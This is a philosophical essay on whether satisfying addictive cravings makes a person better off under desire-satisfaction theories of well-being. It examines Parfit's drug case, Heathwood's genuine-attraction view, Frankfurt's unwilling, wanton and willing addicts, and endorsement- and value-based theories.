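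Savulescu (2010), in *The Fiction of Affliction in Addiction*, accepts that addicted people can come to want a drug rather than like it, but says the same is true of addictions to food or the internet. *The Addict in Us all* partly agrees, arguing that desires based on incentive salience drive ordinary appetites for food, drink and sex as well as addiction. Pickard (2024), in *Craving for drugs*, argues that drug cravings aren't irresistible and that some may differ little from ordinary ones. So Foddy and Savulescu may be right that addictive desires are not a special kind of desire. But according to *The Addict in Us all*, these desires motivate people regardless of what they judge to be valuable or even pleasurable. A strong appetite of this kind need not aim at pleasure, so Foddy and Savulescu can't use pleasure to explain why satisfying it would be good for the person.

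Kennett and colleagues object to avoiding the problem by saying that people always act for some reward, even when nobody can identify it. "Reward" would then mean only whatever motivates a person. It would be trivially true that addicted people seek rewards, and this would not show whether they gain anything.

### Benefit or relief?

Many people who no longer enjoy a drug still get relief from it. One person Kennett and colleagues interviewed compared injecting to no longer bashing your head against a brick wall. Relief makes a real difference to someone with a painful craving, so it is a good reason to supply them with the drug. But it is no reason to give anyone the craving, because without the craving they would have no such pain to relieve.

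Relief can therefore make satisfying a craving seem good in itself when it is good only because it ends something bad. We can separate the two with a case in which someone wakes up with Parfit's craving, which doesn't hurt for the first hour. A doctor offers either the injection or a harmless pill that removes that morning's craving. Neither gives any pleasure, and both prevent the pain that would otherwise follow. If satisfying the craving is good in itself, the injection leaves the person better off than the pill does, by 10 units on the simple theory. If satisfying it is good only because it ends something bad, the two are equally good.

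It is hard to see what the person would lose by taking the pill. The same offer would be much worse for someone who longs to hear a friend play in a concert that evening. The pill would spare them disappointment, but they would miss the concert. A hedonist would explain the difference by the pleasure of the music. If the longing and the craving are equally strong, the simple desire theory can't explain it, because it implies that both people lose the same amount by taking the pill.

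## Is a craving the kind of desire that counts?

Someone seems to lose something if a pill removes their longing to hear a friend play, but not if it removes the morning craving in Parfit's example. A desire theorist could explain this by saying that the longing and the craving are desires in different senses. Heathwood proposed such a theory in 2019, on which a desire matters to well-being only if its object genuinely appeals to the person.

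### Two senses of "want"

Heathwood starts with a story from the philosopher Justin Gosling. After a morning's work, Gosling longs to go for a walk, but a note arrives from a deeply depressed acquaintance who relies on his company. Gosling goes to see him with a sinking heart, and later says he didn't want to go at all. One might object that nobody forced him, so he must have wanted to visit more than he wanted to walk. Both claims seem true, and Heathwood concludes that "want" has two senses.

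To want something in the behavioral sense is to be disposed to act to get it. People want to do whatever they do voluntarily in this sense, and the strength of a behavioral desire depends on what the person would choose it over. To want something in the genuine-attraction sense is to find it appealing, feel some enthusiasm for it, and tend to view it with pleasure or gusto. This kind of desire is stronger the more the thing appeals to the person. Gosling had the stronger behavioral desire to make the visit, but only the walk attracted him.

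Heathwood's theory gives behavioral desires no weight. He supports this with a case from Warren Quinn, who imagined being in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees that is off. In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) describes the man as getting no pleasure from turning on radios and being unable to give a reason for doing it. Quinn could not see how such a state gave him even a weak reason to turn them on. Quinn was criticizing a theory of reasons for action, but Heathwood extends the point to well-being. If something would benefit you, you have some reason to get it, so if the radio man has no reason to turn on a radio, doing so does not benefit him.

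### Two verdicts on Parfit's drug

Parfit doesn't say whether his drug appeals to the people who take it. Heathwood is inclined to think it doesn't, and that they inject themselves each morning much as the radio man turns on radios. In that case, the craving of strength 10 doesn't count. If they are genuinely averse to being addicted, the frustrated wish of strength 3 still counts, so the drug makes them slightly worse off.

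Suppose instead that the drug appeals to them. They are attracted to the way it will make them feel, they get that feeling, and they remain attracted to it while it lasts. Heathwood accepts that this addiction does benefit them, even if they wish they didn't have it. Since the drug has no bad effects, he thinks giving it to them is like introducing someone to a hobby they come to love.

Both verdicts are plausible, but the second is easy to accept because we imagine the person enjoying the drug. In a harder case, which Heathwood credits to a referee, someone finds a drug very appealing, takes it, and unexpectedly feels nothing. Heathwood's view is that if they wanted to feel mellow and relaxed, they have gained nothing, because they didn't get what they wanted. But a recovering heroin user may also find the ritual appealing in itself, from preparing the drug to inserting the needle. Heathwood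 thinks the ritual then does them some good, though the missing high and the regret at having given in probably outweigh it.

People seem to form attachments of this kind. Holton and Berridge cite research in which some smokers preferred puffing on nicotine-free cigarettes to receiving nicotine through a vein. Heathwood calls the benefit of the ritual small, but on his theory it is small only if the attraction is weak. If the ritual attracted someone more than anything else in their life, the theory would imply that going through it did them a great deal of good, even though they felt nothing afterward.

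### Does "wanting" make a drug appealing?

The radio man is closer to someone with a habit such as nail-biting than to a person with an addiction. "Wanting" makes a drug and its cues attractive and hard to ignore, whereas nothing about a radio attracts him. *The Addict in Us all* explains that people can often override a habit once they start to monitor it, but that noticing a craving doesn't remove its force.

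"Wanting" is less clearly a form of genuine attraction. Heathwood describes genuine attraction as a combination of appeal, enthusiasm and a tendency to view the thing with pleasure. These usually occur together, but "wanting" may involve some without the others. The cocaine users who kept pressing a button for a dose they couldn't detect were not aware of finding it appealing, so their desire looks merely behavioral. But someone who looks forward all afternoon to the first drink of the evening is genuinely attracted to it. The same brain process may be involved in both cases. If so, evidence that a person "wants" a drug does not show whether their desire counts on Heathwood's theory.

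Some conscious cravings are harder to classify. Pickard quotes the writer Tove Ditlevsen, who was recovering from an opioid addiction when a lit pharmacy window caught her attention. She began to yearn for the pills, and realized with horror that the yearning was inside her like rot in a tree.

Pickard calls such cravings appetitive desires, a term from Wayne Davis. Heathwood draws on Davis's distinction between kinds of desire, among others. Davis describes the object of an appetitive desire as something we view with pleasure. Pickard takes this to mean at least that the object "beckons", and points out that it can do so even when we don't expect to enjoy it. For example, someone with a toothache may have an appetite for food while knowing that eating will be unpleasant.

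If beckoning were enough for genuine attraction, taking the pills would have done Ditlevsen some good, in proportion to how strongly they beckoned. Heathwood also requires some enthusiasm, which excludes cravings that only beckon. This requirement doesn't settle Ditlevsen's case, because her horror was at the longing, and she may still have viewed the pills themselves with enthusiasm.

Heathwood allows that desire can also be described as a single state that varies in its influence on the will and in its "violence", David Hume's word for how much a passion disturbs us. Railton similarly suggests that desire combines a degree of positive attraction with a degree of striving. A desire theorist could use this to deal with sensitization by counting only the attraction. On the simple theory, the man whose drinking frustrates 15 units of other desires became better off drinking once his craving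 doubled from 10 to 20. But if only the striving doubled and the attraction stayed the same, the total for drinking is still 10 − 15 = −5, so he is better off sober, even if he finds it hard to stay sober.

This is a better answer than the simple theory gives, but it depends on measuring a desire by how much its object appeals to the person, not by how violent the desire is. Heathwood treats the two as much the same, yet a craving that keeps someone pacing the room is violent whether or not the drug appeals to them. The answer also assumes that sensitization leaves the drug's appeal unchanged. Experiments showing that liking stays the same don't establish this, because they measure how pleasant a thing is once a person or animal has it, not how appealing it seems beforehand.

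### The smoker who craves with gusto

Heathwood describes a man who gives up smoking because he knows it causes cancer. For a month, he craves cigarettes almost constantly but always resists. In the behavioral sense, he most wants not to smoke, and he gets this at every moment, yet he would never want to repeat that month.

Suppose a smoker has one craving of strength 8 each day and resists it with a resolution of strength 10. A theory that counts both desires implies that abstaining for 30 days gives him (10 − 8) × 30 = 60 units of well-being. Heathwood's theory doesn't count the resolution, because not smoking has no real appeal for him, while he wants the cigarettes "with gusto". Abstaining therefore gives him −8 × 30 = −240, whereas smoking would have given him 240. Normally, avoiding cancer would more than make up for this. But if he dies of an unrelated brain aneurysm at the end of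 the month, Heathwood concludes that he would have been better off smoking.

This is persuasive as an account of a miserable month, but it also shows that Heathwood's theory does not exclude all addictive cravings. Many people who crave a drug look forward to it as eagerly as this man does to a cigarette, and their cravings count fully under the theory.

A hedonist would also say that the smoker had a bad month, because it was unpleasant and he missed the pleasure of smoking. To separate the two theories, suppose that he looks forward to each cigarette as eagerly as ever but no longer feels any pleasure or relief when he smokes it. Heathwood could say that the man wanted the pleasure and didn't get it, which may often be true. But Holton and Berridge hold that a sensitized craving is a desire for the drug itself and doesn't depend on any belief that the drug will be pleasant. If they are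 right, the man may be getting what he craves.

Heathwood could give a better reply only by adding to his 2019 theory. He thinks that if we are genuinely attracted to something and believe that we have it, we thereby take pleasure in it, though the theory doesn't depend on this view. On this view, a man who gets no pleasure from a cigarette isn't genuinely attracted to it while he smokes it. If a desire must also last until its object arrives, as Heathwood required in 2005, the cigarette does him no good. But in 2019 Heathwood wants to count desires for the future as well as the present, so the man's earlier eagerness could still make the cigarette good for him.

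Pickard gives a separate reason to think that the craving doesn't last. A person can crave what they don't have, or more of what they do have, but they can't crave the very thing they already have. Once the man is smoking, his craving for that cigarette is over, or has become a craving for the next one. Similarly, someone eating chips they no longer enjoy may still want another. If a desire must last to count, what matters is whether smoking appeals to the man while he smokes.

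Requiring the desire to last gives the right answer about the smoker, but combined with Heathwood's view of pleasure, it makes the theory much more like hedonism. On that view, nobody can knowingly have something that genuinely attracts them without enjoying it. Satisfying a craving without pleasure would then never be a counterexample, but only because no such satisfaction would count toward well-being without pleasure.

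### More like an intention than a desire?

Another way to exclude cravings is to deny that they are ordinary desires. According to Holton and Berridge, an addictive craving is more like an intention, because it leads directly to action unless the person stops it. Someone who has an ordinary desire to see the Pyramids, by contrast, weighs it against other desires before forming an intention to go or to stay at home. Cravings are also less sensitive to beliefs. Someone who decides that St. Petersburg is too Western to be worth a trip will probably lose the desire to go, but believing that a drug is harmful doesn't usually weaken a craving for it.

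Holton and Berridge still call a craving a desire, but Gibson, in the Blog of the APA's *Reconciling the Manifest and Scientific Images of Addiction*, calls the states that drug cues trigger "hybrid intentions". Like intentions, they persist and control what a person does, but they arise without a decision and do not respond to the person's judgment. Gibson also contrasts them with natural appetites. A large meal makes more food unattractive for a while, but a craving can return for as long as the cues are there, which may be why some people feel they can never get enough of a drug.

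Classifying a craving as a hybrid intention and not a desire doesn't exclude it from Heathwood's theory unless its object also lacks appeal. Other desire theorists might say that satisfying such a craving is not getting what one wants. But Heathwood says that if attraction is not really desire, he is a "genuine attraction theorist" and not a desire theorist. A state can bypass deliberation and still have an appealing object, as when a child grabs a slice of cake without thinking but finds it very appealing.

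Cravings may also bypass deliberation less than this suggests. Pickard imagines someone with a severe alcohol addiction who is about to drink a glass of vodka when the bartender convinces them that it is poison. They still crave vodka, but they won't drink from the glass unless they want to die. If they think there is only a one-in-ten chance that it is poison, some people in their position might drink it and others might not. These are predictions rather than experimental results, but treatment programs provide related evidence. Those that offer prizes, vouchers or paid work in return for abstinence are highly effective. Gibson accepts that people respond to incentives, as do Holton and Berridge, and they explain this by saying that a person can still restrain a craving. But the more a craving has to compete with beliefs and other goals, the more it resembles an ordinary desire.

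Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder give a different reason to think that a drug's pull can be stronger than the desire for it. As Pober explains, they hold that desiring something consists in the brain's reward system treating it as a reward when it arrives. Addiction makes the system predict too much reward, which increases a person's motivation but not their desire. Arpaly and Schroeder use this to argue that people with addictions deserve less blame, but it could also mean that satisfying a craving is less beneficial. If a drug's pull has a strength of 10 and the desire behind it a strength of only 2, a desire theorist could count just the 2. Pober objects that the brain's response to a reward comes too late to explain why someone pursued it. A man who buys a candy bar he loved as a child, and finds it far too sweet, surely wanted it when he bought it. Pober therefore identifies desire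 with the predicted reward. The excess prediction is then part of the desire, and all 10 units count. Both theories depend on an account of reward prediction that Berridge disputes.

### Three reasons for craving a drug

So far, the discussion has mostly treated cravings as products of sensitization. Pickard argues that people crave drugs for at least three kinds of reason, which can overlap.

Incentive-sensitization theory specifically explains cue-induced cravings. In their purest form, these cravings have only a neurobiological explanation, not a psychological one. The person wants the drug for its own sake and may be unable to make sense of wanting it. Pickard finds this experience in the philosopher Owen Flanagan's account of his own addiction. Flanagan sincerely wanted not to use and told his family and doctors so, but he kept using.

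Goal-focused cravings are for what a drug does, such as relieving pain, giving energy or making it easier to be with other people. Pickard cites a study of people addicted to both cocaine and heroin, in which cocaine use and craving were associated with good moods, and heroin with sadness and anger. Someone with such a craving wants the drug as a means, so the argument from addiction does not apply. Taking the drug may still give them comfort or company, which other theories of well-being can count too.

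Attachment-based cravings arise when a drug has become as important in someone's life as an old friend or a lover. Some homeless heroin users told ethnographers Philippe Bourgois and Jeff Schonberg that heroin was their "old lady" and that they had been faithful to her for over twenty years. People with this attachment want the drug for more than its effects, and might still grieve for the drug if they found the same comfort elsewhere.

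A desire theorist would find it difficult to exclude this last kind of craving. The person wants the drug for its own sake and can explain why, and the desire is part of their sense of who they are. In these respects, it is like wanting to see an old friend, which is the kind of desire the theory is supposed to count. A purely cue-induced craving has none of this meaning for the person, so it is a better example for the argument from addiction.

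### Wanting the drug or dreading its absence

*Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* suggests a different way to discount some cravings. It argues that what we call a desire is often a mixture of attraction and aversion. Getting something we are attracted to is good for us, but failing to get it is not in itself bad. Getting something we are averse to is bad for us, but avoiding it is not in itself good. For example, someone who would hate to be covered in ants is not much better off for each walk to work without ants, and someone who would love to be on television is not much worse off for each day without an interview.

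Suppose a craving consists of an attraction of strength 2 to the drug and an aversion of strength 8 to going without it. Getting the drug does the person 2 units of good, and going without it does them 8 units of harm. This explains why supplying someone who already has the craving can be a real kindness, even though giving them the craving was hardly a favor. Antifrustrationism explains this too, but only by denying that a satisfied desire ever leaves a person better off than if they had never had the desire. Separating attraction from aversion avoids that denial, because someone who falls in love or finishes a long-planned book gets something that attracted them, and so benefits.

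The paper doesn't discuss drugs, but it ends by suggesting that the Buddhist warning against *taṇhā*, a word better translated as "craving" than as "desire", may be right about aversion. Aversion seems to describe someone who takes a drug mainly because they dread withdrawal. It doesn't fit Heathwood's smoker, who is attracted to cigarettes, and it doesn't fit "wanting" very well, since a cue draws people toward a drug without necessarily making them dread its absence.

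### Is the exclusion principled?

About a dozen other philosophers had already drawn something like Heathwood's distinction, mostly for purposes unrelated to well-being. This gives him a good answer to the suspicion that desire theorists drew these distinctions just to avoid a counterexample. The distinction also handles cases that don't involve drugs. If you give a friend the last slice of pizza while craving it yourself, you do what you most want in the behavioral sense, but you still make a sacrifice. Similarly, a museum visitor who overhears people talking about how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur might come to want not to be eaten by one. She would choose this over almost anything else, but acquiring and satisfying this desire doesn't make her any better off.

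Heathwood considers whether his theory excludes too much. His example is a being that pursues goals, such as winning at chess, although nothing ever appeals to it. He thinks winning does such a being no good, just as it did the chess computer Deep Blue no good. People who disagree may be picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who is calm but cares about things. Heathwood's view seems right if the being really doesn't mind losing.

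Excluding addictive cravings as a class is harder to justify. The brain system behind them also produces ordinary appetites, as *The Addict in Us all* argues. Pickard cites a supporting brain-scan study by Leonie Koban and colleagues, who found a pattern of brain activity that predicts how strongly people say they crave drugs or food. On this measure, drug users' response to drug cues looked the same as healthy people's response to food cues. A rule that excluded every desire from this system would also exclude a hungry person's desire for dinner.

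A narrower rule would exclude only desires that result from a malfunction. Holton and Berridge describe a system that normally makes people want things in proportion to the pleasure or other benefits those things have given them. It does this by attaching desire to whatever they are consuming when dopamine rises. Because drugs raise dopamine directly, people come to want them whether or not they bring any benefit. Holton and Berridge think this is as clear a case of an irrational intrinsic desire as we are likely to find.

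This rule would exclude drug cravings and keep hunger, but it would also keep cravings to gamble, because gambling doesn't act on dopamine directly as drugs do. It would be odd if a gambler gained by satisfying a joyless craving but a cocaine user with an equally joyless craving did not. A more serious problem for a desire theorist is that the rule judges desires by whether they track benefits. It can explain which desires count only if some things are already good for people before they want them, which a desire-satisfaction theory denies.

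Heathwood's distinction avoids this problem, but it needs a test of whether a thing genuinely appeals to someone. We can't infer that a joyless craving lacks appeal from the claim that satisfying it would do the person no good, because the distinction is supposed to explain why it would do no good. *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* suggests that attraction involves a kind of pleasure in anticipation. This would give us an independent test, since we can ask people whether they enjoy the thought of a drug without asking whether the drug is good for them. By this test, the smoker's craving would probably count even if he no longer enjoyed cigarettes, but a craving felt only as a grim compulsion would not. A desire theorist who adopted the test, however, would be using pleasure to decide which desires matter.

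## Does it matter whether the person endorses the craving?

A desire theorist can ask whether the person endorses the craving, rather than rely on how appealing the drug seems. Many people with addictions want a drug and also want to stop wanting it. In *What is it like to be an addict*, Flanagan calls his own case a "performative inconsistency" because he kept using while sincerely wanting not to. He asks whether someone in this state is acting at all, or is only the place where a series of things happens.

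A person endorses a desire when they want to have it, judge that its object is worth having, or commit themselves to acting on it. If only endorsed desires count toward well-being, satisfying a craving the person does not endorse does them no good, however strong the craving is.

### Frankfurt's three addicts

Most discussions of endorsement start from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as take a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A person has a second-order volition when they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

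One can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats people with addictions and wants to feel a craving for their drug to understand them better. The doctor wants to have the desire but not to act on it, and may take care to make acting on it impossible.

Frankfurt then describes three men with the same physical addiction, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to win. In Frankfurt's view, this makes the desire to refrain more truly his own, so he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moves him to take the drug.

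The wanton addict has no second-order volitions. He may feel the same conflict between wanting the drug and wanting to refrain, and he may plan carefully how to get it, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt counts all animals and very young children as wantons, and perhaps some adults.

The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If his craving began to fade, he would do what he could to restore it.

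### From freedom to well-being

Frankfurt used these cases to explain free will and moral responsibility. The unwilling addict's will isn't free, because it isn't the will he wants. The willing addict's will isn't free either, since the craving would win even if he didn't want it to, but he takes the drug freely and may be responsible for taking it. It doesn't follow that the drug is good for the willing addict and not for the unwilling one. People can freely do things that make them worse off, and Frankfurt remarks that someone with all possible freedom might still lack other good things.

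Frankfurt touches on well-being when he says that people want free will because having it satisfies their second-order desires and lacking it frustrates them. But the simple desire theory already accounts for this, because it subtracts the harm of frustrating a person's wish to be rid of a craving from the benefit of satisfying the craving. An endorsement theory needs the further premise that a person's attitude to a desire determines whether satisfying it counts toward well-being at all.

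There are two ways to fill this in. On a veto version, a desire counts unless the person wants not to have it. On an approval version, it counts only if the person wants to have it. Suppose that each of Frankfurt's addicts has a craving of strength 10 and satisfies it every day. The unwilling addict also has a wish of strength 3 to be free of the craving, and the willing addict has a wish of strength 3 to keep it. If the restriction applies only to first-order desires, the daily totals are:

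| | Simple theory | Veto version | Approval version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict | 10 − 3 = 7 | −3 | −3 |
| Wanton addict | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Willing addict | 10 + 3 = 13 | 13 | 13 |

Both versions imply that the drug makes the unwilling addict worse off, as the endorsement theorist wants. They differ about the wanton. On the veto version, the drug does him as much good as it does on the simple theory, even if he gets no pleasure from it, because he never objects to the craving.

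The approval version avoids this, but it also implies that a drink does a thirsty baby no good, since a baby can't approve of its thirst. A theorist could exempt creatures that can't form second-order desires. But adults rarely form them about everyday wants, such as a sandwich or a seat on the bus. The approval version would have to ignore these wants too, or count desires that people would approve of if asked.

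It is also hard to see why only first-order desires should need endorsement. But if the unwilling addict's wish to be free of the craving counts only when he endorses that wish, he needs a third-order desire to endorse it, a fourth-order desire to endorse the third, and so on.

### Desires and values

Frankfurt saw that the series of higher-order desires could go on forever, but he held that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one desire, which leaves no further question to ask. Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, replied that this is arbitrary. Second-order volitions are "themselves simply desires", so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire. A person might not care which of their second-order desires wins, and so be a kind of wanton about them.

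Watson was also writing about freedom, but his objection matters just as much for well-being. If the wish to be rid of a craving is just another desire, and a weaker one, it is unclear why that wish should cancel the craving rather than count against it. Heathwood takes this position and is inclined to count first-order and second-order desires alike, whether or not they are autonomous.

Watson instead distinguishes desiring a thing from valuing it, which involves thinking it good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He sees no value in doing so, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

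A person can have a lasting desire and see no value in satisfying it. Watson compares a man who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him with a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. The first man thinks he is giving up something of value, while the second doesn't think he is losing anything. An unwilling addict may see his drug as the second man sees sex, in which case he would lose nothing, by his own standards, if he went without it.

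Watson accepts that any desire can give someone a reason to act if leaving it unsatisfied would make them suffer. But this is a reason to get rid of the desire, and a tranquilizer or a cold shower may do that just as well as satisfying it. Watson's point applies to the choice between an injection and a pill that removes the morning craving. If the person doesn't value the injection, the pill gives them everything they have reason to want. But someone who values hearing a friend play would lose something by taking a pill that removed the longing to go.

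A theory based on values can also treat drug cravings differently from hunger, even if the same brain system produces both. Most people value eating partly because they get hungry, and would feel a loss if they lived on tasteless capsules and never felt hungry again. Watson thinks they value having the appetite as well as satisfying it. Some smokers may feel the same about a cigarette after a good meal, and their craving would then count. An unwilling addict would be glad never to have the craving again.

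In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis tries to explain valuing in terms of desire. He holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. He describes a thoughtful addict who desires a euphoric daze but wants not to desire it. The addict doesn't desire an ordinary, sober state of mind, but he wishes he did. On Lewis's account, he therefore values sobriety and not the daze.

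Frankfurt's doctor is a difficulty for Lewis's account because the doctor desires to desire the drug but doesn't seem to value it. One could reply that the doctor wants the craving only as a means to helping patients, and that valuing a thing requires wanting to desire it for its own sake. Watson's objection is harder to answer, because valuing on Lewis's account is still only another desire.

Desire theorists can avoid that objection by adopting Watson's account, but then well-being depends on people's judgments about what is good, which may not be about what is good for them. A surgeon might give up drinking only because her patients deserve steady hands. She values sobriety, but she may regard it as a sacrifice. Theorists who count only judgments about what is good for oneself have to explain what those judgments are about. Those judgments can't simply be predictions of what the person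 will judge.

### Is an endorsed desire more truly one's own?

Frankfurt and Watson both try to explain how one of two conflicting desires can be more truly the person's own. Their accounts could also explain why endorsement matters to well-being, since intuitively a person gains nothing when a desire that is alien to them is satisfied. Experimental philosophers have studied whether people do see disowned desires as alien.

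Joshua Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, explains the results with stories about a woman called Sandra. In one, she craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people think her craving isn't part of her true self. In a reversed version, Sandra has a visceral aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose it, because her friends use heroin and she wants to fit in. According to Knobe, people tend to say the aversion is part of her true self, which they wouldn't say if they were judging by what she rejects.

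Knobe's explanation is that people think of the true self as whatever draws someone toward the good. They think heroin is bad, so they don't count the craving as part of Sandra's true self, but they do count the aversion, regardless of what she thinks of either.

In the third story, the desires are neither good nor bad. Sandra is a student who strongly wants to study one subject, but whenever she reflects, she concludes that she ought to study another. She stays up at night reading about the first subject, but wants to stop wanting to study it. Knobe reports that most people see the desire she rejects as more a part of her true self than the one she endorses on reflection.

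Knobe's post is a summary and gives no sample sizes or percentages, so it shows the direction of the effects but not their size. The third story may also favor the unreflective desire, because someone who stays up reading about a subject is probably enjoying it, and people may be responding to that enjoyment.

These judgments are about the true self, not about what benefits Sandra, so an endorsement theory could be correct even if most people think of the self differently. But the results weaken one argument for such a theory. People may feel that an addict's craving isn't really the addict's own because they think heroin is bad, and if so, that feeling doesn't show that endorsement matters. It would also be circular to use the true self to work out what is good for someone if people identify the true self by deciding what is good.

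### Pain is bad even if the sufferer disowns the desire that it stop

Parfit raised a different problem for the veto version when he considered it as a response to his imaginary drug case. Someone in great pain strongly wants the pain to stop. They would also prefer not to have this desire, because on Parfit's view a sensation is painful only if the person dislikes it, so losing the dislike would end the pain. If desires that a person would prefer not to have don't count, this one doesn't either, and it follows, absurdly, that being in great pain can't be bad for them.

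Suppose someone in pain has a desire of strength 50 for the pain to stop, but wants to be rid of that desire. The simple theory implies that the pain lowers the person's well-being by 50 units, and the veto version implies that it doesn't lower it at all. The approval version has the same problem, since someone who wants to be rid of a desire doesn't approve of having it.

A defender could appeal to second-order volitions instead. The person in pain would rather not have the desire for relief, but while they have it, they want it to move them, for example to take a painkiller. The unwilling addict wants his craving not to move him. A theory that excludes only desires the person doesn't want to act on would therefore count the desire for pain relief and exclude the unwilling addict's craving.

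This reply works for Frankfurt's addict but not for Parfit's. People on Parfit's drug regret being addicted, but each morning they probably want to act on the craving, since resisting it will soon hurt. If so, the craving counts, and the theory again implies that they are 7 units better off every day. The defender might discount endorsement that rests only on the pain of resisting. The theory would then depend on why people endorse a desire as well as whether they do.

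Another reply separates attractions from aversions. Fanciullo's *Desire, Aversion, and Welfare* describes a view, recently defended by several desire theorists, that getting what we are attracted to is good for us and getting what we are averse to is bad for us. The desire for pain to stop is an aversion to the pain. An endorsement theorist could therefore require people to endorse their attractions but count all their aversions. The pain would then lower the person's well-being by 50 units whatever they thought of their aversion to it, while a craving that consisted only of a disowned attraction to the drug would not count.

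There are reasons to distinguish the two attitudes besides avoiding Parfit's objection. Fanciullo cites evidence that they depend on different parts of the brain, and they come with different feelings. Someone looking forward to a meal feels delight when it seems to be coming and disappointment when it doesn't, while someone who dreads missing a flight feels anxiety when that seems likely and relief when they get to the airport on time.

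In some other cases, too, disowning an aversion makes no difference. A man may think his phobia of spiders is ridiculous and long to be rid of it, but being covered in spiders would still be awful for him. Similarly, heroin might be horrible for Sandra in the reversed story even though she wishes she didn't mind it.

However, if a craving is partly a dread of going without the drug, that dread would still count, so refusing someone the drug could be bad for them even if they disowned the craving.

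Fanciullo thinks the view behind this reply is mistaken because it can't explain why feelings such as disappointment are bad. If the only thing bad for a person is getting what they are averse to, then disappointment about a canceled pizza is bad only if the person is averse to feeling disappointed. According to Fanciullo, people feel anxious when they notice they are getting something they are averse to, so the disappointment should always bring anxiety, but it usually doesn't. And if it did, the anxiety would be bad only because the person was averse to it too, which would bring more anxiety, and so on without end.

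A desire theorist could deny that every aversion produces a separate feeling. Aversion to one's disappointment may just be part of what makes the disappointment unpleasant. If Fanciullo is right, pain is bad because of how it feels, not because it frustrates a desire. An endorsement theorist who accepted this would have an easy answer to Parfit, but would no longer hold that getting or not getting what one wants is all that matters.

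### Endorsing a craving that gives nothing

People in pain disown a desire that seems to matter to their well-being. The willing addict raises the opposite problem, because he endorses his craving even though satisfying it may do him no good.

Frankfurt's willing addict is "altogether delighted" with his condition, and a hedonist would say that this delight is already good for him. To test whether endorsement matters in itself, we need a case without the delight. Suppose someone takes Parfit's drug every morning and feels nothing before, during or after the injection, but calmly wants to have the craving and to act on it. They get 13 units a day on every version in the table.

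Suppose Parfit has two drugs. One produces a craving that people wish they didn't have, and the other produces the same craving together with a wish to keep it. On both endorsement theories, the first drug leaves people 3 units a day worse off, and the second leaves them 13 units a day better off. Yet the second drug adds only the wish to keep the craving, which people satisfy by continuing to have a craving that they satisfy by injecting themselves. It is hard to believe that adding this wish turns a harm into a large benefit.

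Watson's theory does better here, because someone can want to have a craving without thinking that the drug is any good. But a person could also sincerely come to value the injections. A desire theorist might then accept that the drug benefits that person, arguing that nobody else's standards should decide what is good for them. This position is reasonable, but a theorist who takes it can no longer use endorsement to show that satisfying a joyless craving never benefits anyone.

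### When endorsement comes from shame or pressure

Frankfurt says that a person may form second-order desires capriciously and irresponsibly, and that these desires need not express a moral view or have any particular basis. This is compatible with a theory about the structure of the will, but it is a problem if second-order desires determine what is good for someone.

A woman raised in a family that thought all drinking was wicked might enjoy a glass of wine with dinner once a week, yet feel ashamed and wish she didn't want it. On the veto version, her desire for the wine doesn't count, so satisfying it does her no good and only frustrates her wish to be rid of it. But she seems to have more reason to get rid of the shame than the desire.

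People with addictions often face much stronger disapproval. Someone who says they hate wanting heroin may be expressing a considered view of their life, repeating what their family and doctors think of them, or both, and their words may be the same in each case. Pressure can also make people endorse drug use, as in Knobe's reversed story, where Sandra wants to want heroin because her friends use it.

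Watson deals with cases like these by distinguishing values from attitudes that people have only because of their upbringing. Someone may feel guilty about divorce, and even call it wicked, while seeing no justification for staying married. Watson doesn't count this guilt as one of their values, and thinks people can be as estranged from it as from an appetite. The woman who drinks wine could likewise judge that there is nothing wrong with drinking it, and then her shame wouldn't matter.

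But she might also believe what her family taught her. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would state "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as definitive of a good and fulfilling life. People can absorb a view from their family and still hold it calmly and honestly, so a value that began as shame can pass this test.

The test also requires us to decide which moments are cool ones. Watson points out that a desire can temporarily affect a person's judgment, so that they think its object is worthwhile only while they want it. Levy's account of addiction is similar: a cue makes people briefly judge that they should take the drug. Watson says people are likely to regret such judgments afterward. But someone might regret taking a drug because they are hungover and ashamed, and they aren't in a cool moment then either. If we ask instead what they would think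 with a clearer mind, we replace their actual attitudes with those of an improved version of themselves.

### Endorsing a life

Some philosophers consider whether people endorse their lives, or what they value over time, rather than whether they endorse each desire. L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), holds that people are well off when they are authentically happy, which includes being satisfied with their lives. This satisfaction is authentic if it is informed and autonomous, so satisfaction that comes from ignorance or indoctrination doesn't count.

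Sumner rejects desire theories, partly because desires are about the future. A person can get what they wanted and find that it makes their life no more satisfying. This fits someone whose craving for a drug has grown stronger than their enjoyment of it. On Sumner's theory, well-being depends on whether the person is happy with a life that includes the craving, and the craving's strength does not matter in itself.

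Sumner's autonomy requirement addresses the problem of pressure. If someone is content with their addiction only because a partner has spent years persuading them that they deserve nothing better, their contentment doesn't show that their life is going well. The requirement is harder to apply when the drug itself changes how a person sees their life, because falling in love and becoming a parent can also do this without necessarily making people less autonomous.

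Bykvist's view has no separate test of this kind to exclude attitudes produced by a drug. It holds that a life is good for someone to the extent that they favor it while leading it. If a drug made someone thoroughly approve of an addicted life while they led it, the view implies that this life would be good for them, even if they had dreaded it beforehand.

Valerie Tiberius, in *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018), requires more than approval. She takes values to be fairly stable patterns in which a person's desires, emotions and judgments about what matters support one another, and she holds that people do well by fulfilling values that suit them and can be fulfilled together over time. An unwilling addict's craving isn't a value in this sense, because his judgment and many of his emotions oppose it. A wish to be sober barely counts as one if it rests only on fear of what the neighbors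 think.

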